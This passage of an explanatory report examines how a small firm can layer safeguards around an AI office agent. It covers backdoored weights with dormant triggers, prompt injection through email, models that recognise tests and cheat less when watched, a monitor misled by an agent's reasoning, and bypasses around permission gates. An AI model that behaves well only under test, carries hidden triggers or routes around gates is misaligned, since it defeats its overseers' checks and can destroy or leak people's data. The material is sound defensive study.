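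There is better evidence that layers fail together when they share input. Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic's offline monitor made the same mistake after reading that conclusion in the model's reasoning. Added text also affected a judge in Yang's tests. The DeepSeek judge missed seven of the 87 harmful actions in the unfamiliar collection when it had no description of each action, but none when it had an honest description written by a person. An attacker's dishonest description might cause every judge that reads it to miss more harmful actions, though Yang didn't test this.

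The evidence on credentials comes from incidents such as the Amazon Q attack, not experiments. If the office agent's key can also edit the permission rules, erase the logs and delete backups, anyone who gets the agent to misuse it can defeat prevention, detection and recovery together. The firm can check for this without a measured failure rate by listing what each key can do.

An update can weaken several layers without an attacker. The unrequested model that stood in for one of Yang's judges handled 79% of the harmful actions in the unfamiliar collection, but 32% in the collection used to tune the rules. Yang draws no conclusion about why. A new version can also miss more harmful actions. In separate runs, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 17% and the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 4%, although the older version raised far more false alarms. If the firm's agent and judge both update automatically from one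 provider, both could change at once.

The last common cause is that models can recognise tests, which affects the evidence for the other layers. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models distinguished records of tests from records of real use with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. A test can still be useful if a model recognises it, because the model may behave the same way regardless. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. Correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

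A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result, which covers one task, very tentative. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites mixed results from other work, including little or no effect in open-weight reasoning models.

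Developers don't always report how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found that this recognition had shaped a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. The company gave little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than those the model would otherwise have made.

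The absence of a test could be part of an agent's trigger. In the conditional policy, $T$ would then be 0 whenever the model recognised a test and 1 only in real work. The developer's safety tests, the firm's trial run and the staged cases used to tune a monitor would all show the benign policy, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. The firm could learn more by comparing the agent's test results with logs of its real work, as OpenAI has started to do for its own models.

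## Where independent safeguards are realistic

A firm can look for safeguards that would still work if the agent's model were completely compromised, even though it can't measure every way its layers of defence might fail together. It can use Matsuoka's analysis of large-scale attacks to help find these safeguards.

### The smallest groups of controls that stop an attack

Matsuoka considers a worst case in which agents in many organisations hold the same dormant rule and a common signal sets them all deleting files. Six conditions have to hold at once:

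- $I$: a harmful rule is present in the agents' weights, memory or settings.
- $D$: the rule survives until the attacker needs it.
- $T$: a trigger activates it.
- $A$: the harness gives the agent authority to do the damage.
- $W$: a target that matters is within reach of that authority.
- $U$: detection, containment and recovery fail to keep the damage small.

The attack also needs a route to many agents. A popular model or extension can carry the rule to them ($R_I$), and someone later broadcasts the trigger ($R_T$). An attacker can instead plant the rule after release, for instance in a shared memory ($R_S$), and again broadcast the trigger later. Or infected agents can pass the attack on to one another ($R_P$). Together, the conditions are

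$$
\text{fleet-wide damage} = I \land D \land T \land A \land W \land U \land \bigl[(R_I \land R_T) \lor (R_S \land R_T) \lor R_P\bigr],
$$

where $\lor$ means "or".

A cut set is a group of conditions whose removal closes every route. It is minimal if putting any one of them back would reopen a route. Matsuoka finds eight minimal cut sets. Each of the six core conditions forms one by itself, so defenders who can reliably remove any one of them need nothing else. Defenders who can't must remove every condition in one of the other two sets. They can stop both trigger broadcasts and spread between agents ($\{R_T, R_P\}$), or they can secure releases, control what enters stored state and stop spread between agents ($\{R_I, R_S, R_P\}$). Scanning new models for backdoors closes only one of the three routes.

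Some of the six core conditions are much easier to remove than others, although the logic treats them alike. To remove $I$, $D$ or $T$, a defender has to find a hidden rule, eliminate it or recognise its trigger, whereas removing $A$, $W$ or $U$ requires no knowledge of the trigger. A fixed rule can block bulk deletion, the file server can make a folder read-only, and the firm can keep backups that the agent's credentials can't access. Fixed controls can also block messages between agents.

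A single firm has fewer options. An attacker who wants to wipe only the office firm's drive needs just one email, not a route to many agents. The firm should therefore concentrate on authority, targets and recovery. Leaks can't be undone, so the firm has to limit which secrets the agent can reach and where it can send them.

The model also treats each condition as either present or removed, but most real controls work only some of the time. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) points out that nobody can determine exactly how effective security controls are, and that choosing the best set within a budget is NP-hard on large networks. A firm with one agent, however, has few enough controls to compare them by hand.

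### Whether the gate covers every path

Matsuoka's result for $A$ assumes complete mediation, which means that every path to a protected action goes through the gate. The gate must also be out of the agent's reach. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces complete mediation to Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) and adds that it holds only if the agent has no other way to act. *CONTINUITY* (2026) reports a test in which the researchers added a direct path around their gate. The forbidden action went through, although every check on the normal path still worked correctly.

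In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for ways past the gate in a system that turns written instructions into requirements software can enforce. Of their 1,628 tests, 11 succeeded. None of the 220 tests that called a protected action directly got through, but four of the 132 that started another program did. The other seven successful tests exploited alternative routes, the handling of file paths and fallback procedures.

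The researchers then withdrew their guarantee from every part of the system that could still be bypassed. Only 110 of 250 mandatory requirements (44%) qualified for a gate that blocks violations in advance. For the other 140, the system could only check the result afterwards in an isolated workspace. Most of these requirements concerned doing a task correctly rather than preventing attacks, so the share could be quite different for an office agent. Still, a firm may not be able to put a complete gate around everything it cares about.

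Built-in controls need the same scrutiny. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that none of six widely used agent frameworks fully enforced the stops its controls implied, and closed the gaps with a gate outside the frameworks.

A gate can also contain a language model, which makes it less independent of the other layers. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts the requests that an agent's programs make to the operating system, before the system carries them out. Fixed rules settle the requests they cover, and an LLM decides the rest. The gate stores each verdict for the rest of the run, and the LLM can extend permission for one file to everything in a folder above it. This avoids repeated checks, but an email that fools the LLM once could give the agent access to the whole projects folder. The firm should count this gate as another LLM judge for the requests that reach the LLM.

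Complete mediation is most realistic for a few actions at the point where they take effect. For instance, if the file server limits what the agent's credentials allow, the firm doesn't have to list every tool and command that might lead to a deletion. The *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) design applies this idea to cloud systems, which reject any change made without a separate broker's credentials. The broker then becomes a common cause of failure, so the firm should keep backups under credentials that neither the agent nor the broker holds.

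### The same backdoor in four deployments

Matsuoka applies the model to four deployments, any of which could run the same backdoored weights.

| Deployment | Controls outside the model | What an attack could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Local chat model | No tools, credentials, network access or memory between sessions | Produce misleading text, or get a user to disclose something |
| Isolated tool agent | Sandbox, fixed start-up files, no outside connections or messages to other agents, restorable snapshots | Destroy the workspace until someone restores it |
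| Networked fleet with shared memory | Very few: broad tools, common credentials, changeable extensions and no separate recovery system | Delete data across the fleet and reinfect repaired agents |
| Hardened networked fleet | Signed releases, controlled memory writes, a filter on messages between agents, minimal permissions, unalterable backups and external logs | Cause isolated failures |

These verdicts come from reasoning about the conditions, not from experiments, and they assume the listed controls work. The hardened fleet's signed releases, for example, don't help if the original developer planted the backdoor. Matsuoka has at least two external controls on each route, so this weakness alone wouldn't make the attack possible again.

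The office agent is only one agent, but it has much in common with the networked fleet. It reads outside email, writes its own memory and can delete shared files. Ordinary administrative changes would bring it closer to the hardened design: narrower credentials, start-up files that it can't change, and backups under a separate account.

A firm that later runs several kinds of agent also has to consider how they affect each other. Suppose one infected networked agent infects on average $a$ other networked agents and $b$ more isolated ones before someone removes it. One infected isolated agent infects $c$ networked agents and $d$ isolated ones. If $a$ and $d$ are both below 1, an infection would die out within either group alone. It can still be expected to grow across the two groups when

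$$
bc > (1-a)(1-d).
$$

With Matsuoka's invented values of $a = 0.75$, $b = 0.40$, $c = 0.55$ and $d = 0.45$, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is about 0.14, so the infection grows. Testing each group separately would have missed this growth. A second invented case lowers all four values by isolating messages, quarantining imported data and removing infected agents faster, and the infection dies out.

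### Placing defences around the office agent

The table shows what the firm can expect from each layer. Protected backups have their own row because they depend on little else.

| Layer | What it receives | What it shares with other layers | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model file, test answers and sometimes activations | Training data, and possibly a base model, with LLM judges | Some planted or accidental triggers before installation |
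| Inference | One request, its activations and the output | The email text; a probe also depends on the agent's weights | Many plain prompt injections and some backdoors |
| Stored state | Proposed memory entries, settings and their origins | The harness, which also runs many permission checks | Rules that emails or extensions try to save |
| Tool permissions | The proposed action and its arguments | The harness and its credentials, unless the file server enforces the limits | Forbidden deletions and transfers from any of the four origins |
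| Monitoring | Tool calls, logs and sometimes the agent's reasoning | The email text, and often a model provider | Some harmful edits and messages that the rules allow |
| Human review | Whatever the harness displays | The harness's evidence, and sometimes the agent's own account | A few important actions, if the reviewer has time and good evidence |
| Protected backups | Earlier versions of files | Very little, if accounts and administrators are separate | Permanent loss of files, but not leaks |

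The firm can guard against a rule in the weights, planted or accidental, by installing the developer's own release and testing it with likely cues. It can guard against a rule in stored state by controlling what the agent saves, and against prompt injection by filtering incoming text and letting only an agent without passwords read the mail. Each of these defences covers one or two of the four origins. The firm should first set up restrictions at the file server and separate backups, which cover all four, because it doesn't know which kind of trigger it will face.

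These two are also the closest to independent of any pair in the table. Neither reads the email or runs a language model, and they can have different credentials and administrators. They still share some risks, such as an administrator who manages both or a flaw in software they both use.

A permission gate and an LLM judge are the next best pair if the gate's rules fit the agent's work. Yang's results suggest that they fail in different ways, but both usually rely on the harness to pass them the real action. Two LLM judges that read the same email are a much weaker pair.

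The firm needs a fixed rule for which check prevails when a gate and a judge disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes that a mechanical rejection always override an LLM's approval. The judge could still hold an action that the gate allows. Under this rule, a persuasive email that misleads the judge can't reverse the gate's refusal, but the firm will get some extra false alarms.

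### Where published defences are missing

Chu compares the published defences on a grid of seven layers and four time scales. The time scales describe the gap between the start of an attack and the harm, which can fall within one model call, within one session or across sessions through memory. On the fourth time scale, the harm doesn't depend on session boundaries, because it comes from a dormant backdoor or from gradual drift in the agent's behaviour. The numbers below show how many of Chu's 15 classes of defence claim to cover each cell.

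| Layer | One model call | One session | Across sessions | Dormant or gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3 | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| Reasoning | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Memory | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Tools | 4 | 3 | 1 | **0** |
| Coordination among agents | 1 | 2 | 1 | **0** |
| Supply chain | 3 | 2 | **0** | **0** |
| Governance | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Seven of the 28 cells are empty, and six of them concern attacks that outlast a session. Chu says attacks have been documented in three of the seven. The number appears to be at least four, because the survey also lists six papers in the cell for dormant attacks on the model, including one on attacking individual neurons.

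The grid is a rough guide. It records what papers claim to cover, not how well the defences work. Each class is based on a single paper, and one person did all the sorting. The cell for dormant attacks on the model is empty, but researchers have since tested several ways to find or remove backdoors.

The empty cell for tools and dormant attacks is misleading for another reason. Chu argues that a control at one layer can't detect or block an attack at another. The proof depends on the attack leaving no mark on anything the control examines. That may be true of a dormant backdoor, but not of one that has fired and made the agent propose a deletion. A gate can block the deletion without detecting the backdoor. Chu's recommended defences against sleeper agents include checks on the model's origin, audits of fine-tuning, inspection of the weights and long-term monitoring, but no limit on tools,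 which is a serious omission for an agent allowed to delete files.

The gaps in the supply chain look more real. An extension might behave well for months after the firm approves it, then start saving harmful notes after an update. The firm can pin the version it uses, review each update and apply the same limits on memory and files as before. But Chu's survey offers no tested defence designed for this case.

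### Who can act at each layer

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among developers, deployers, tool and harness providers, outside services and users, and recommends guidance that matches what each controls.

Only the model's developer can screen its original training data or compare every stage of training. The office firm, as the deployer, decides which credentials the agent gets, where the logs go and who can delete the backups. It could also test an open-weight model's activations, but a firm of forty people probably has nobody who knows how.

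Tool and harness providers may have the most influence over small firms, because they choose the default settings. OpenClaw's unused sandbox is an example. A provider would protect many customers who never open the settings by turning on a sandbox by default, making new credentials read-only, and asking for approval again when a tool's description changes. Outside services can also help by refusing requests that exceed an agent's authority.

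The office manager, as the user, can give the agent narrow tasks and withdraw permissions it no longer needs. The Forum notes that the possible damage grows with the permissions users grant. Users shouldn't have to watch the agent constantly to prevent damage that a provider or deployer could prevent with a fixed limit.

Operators don't always have an incentive to adopt this arrangement. Chu observes that the operator pays for better controls, while much of the harm may fall on users and third parties. If the office agent leaks a client list, for instance, the clients suffer part of the harm.

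Governments have so far mainly offered guidance on this. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies published advice on adopting agents (CISA, 2026). According to TinyFish, a company site that quotes the document, the agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. The US standards institute NIST plans separate sets of security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems.

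### External limits or better weights

The main argument for spending on external limits is that they work whether or not the model has a hidden rule. Matsuoka concludes that deployers should aim to keep data secret and intact without having to trust the model. A firm can also put many of these limits in place without waiting for new research.

A gate on the agent's actions doesn't stop harm done through permitted actions. Chu imagines a financial adviser agent whose trigger is a marker in the production system's instructions. It gives sound advice in testing, then slightly favours certain securities once deployed. No single recommendation is plainly wrong, and giving recommendations is the agent's job, so the gate has no forbidden action to block.

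Even a careful auditor would be slow to notice a backdoored adviser. Suppose an honest adviser would recommend a certain fund to 10% of clients, and the backdoored one recommends it to 15%. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm needs roughly 250 recommendations for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor would also have to know which fund to look at and what the honest rate should be.

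Flawed code raises the same problem. Matsuoka reports that in the sleeper-agent experiments of Hubinger and colleagues, the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the models' code by up to five times. A coding agent must be allowed to write code, and a small flaw can look like an ordinary mistake. *Kairos* (2026), which holds and checks an agent's actions at the system boundary, explicitly excludes harm from the text of the agent's replies. It also acknowledges that whether an action is authorised often depends on intent, which no monitor can fully specify in advance.

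Work on the weights can address these harms at their source and has made some progress. Matsuoka reports that the trigger scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. For models trained to write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six cases. The scanner is useful for choosing a model, but not enough to rely on alone.

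The best division of spending depends on what the agent does and who is paying. The office firm should put most of its money into external limits, because its worst likely losses are deleted files and leaked data, and it can do little about the weights. A company that sells financial advice or writes software with agents needs those limits too, but should spend much more on checking the agents' work. For example, it could run security tests on all code and have experts answer a sample of client questions without seeing the agent's advice. Developers of widely used models should spend heavily on the weights, because one repair there reaches every customer.

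### Testing independence in practice

A firm can learn a good deal about whether its safeguards are independent without calculating a correlation. It can start by having an administrator log in with the agent's credentials and try to delete a test file, edit the gate's rules, erase a log entry, shorten how long backups are kept and delete a backup. Every attempt should fail. The administrator should then repeat the last three with the gate's credentials, since an attacker might obtain those instead.

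These tests don't involve the agent's model, so it cannot recognise them as tests and behave well. *CONTINUITY* takes the same approach, sending harmful requests straight to the controls on the assumption that the model is already hostile.

The firm next runs a failure drill in a copy of the system. It switches off one layer at a time, stages a harmful action on worthless files and records what stops it. If the LLM judge's provider has an outage, for example, the harness should hold irreversible actions instead of letting them through unchecked. During the drill, the firm should also restart the agent, restore the projects folder from backup and confirm that no poisoned note comes back with it.

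Matsuoka proposes a harder version, in which testers make one limit absolute, such as blocking all outside connections, and then see whether a capable model can rebuild the missing ability by combining its other tools. If it can, the limit was not complete. Testers could look first at other programs and fallback routes, because *Who Holds the Pen?* found several bypasses through these and none by direct calls. The number of tests also matters, because at the overall rate of 11 bypasses in 1,628 tests, a random set of 100 would have had only about an even chance of finding one.

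Finally, the firm should test the full stack, because Yang found that a layer's accuracy alone doesn't predict what it adds. In a hypothetical trial, the firm runs 200 staged attacks through the full stack and through versions with one layer removed.

| Version of the stack | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| All layers | 4 |
| Without the permission gate | 38 |
| Without the first LLM judge | 13 |
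| Without the second LLM judge | 5 |

The second judge stopped only one attack that everything else missed. It might still be worth keeping if it costs little, but the firm would probably gain more by studying the four attacks that got past every layer. The firm should also run ordinary work through each version to see how many false alarms each layer adds.

The record should show where each attack stopped as well as whether it succeeded. In one setup described by *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026), the model complied with the attack every time, but the software around it blocked every action. A firm that recorded only the final result might conclude that the model was safe and move it to a harness with weaker controls. The paper cites this setup as evidence that the model's compliance and the agent's execution are independent events. The result shows that the model can comply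 without the agent carrying out the attack, but not how often both defences would fail on the same attack.

Matsuoka recommends recording four outcomes separately: whether the agent recognised the attack, whether it refused, whether an external control blocked the action, and whether the system recovered without loss. Only the last two are dependable when the model itself may be compromised. The firm should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the harness, an extension or a credential, since any of these changes can create a way around a gate that previously covered every path.
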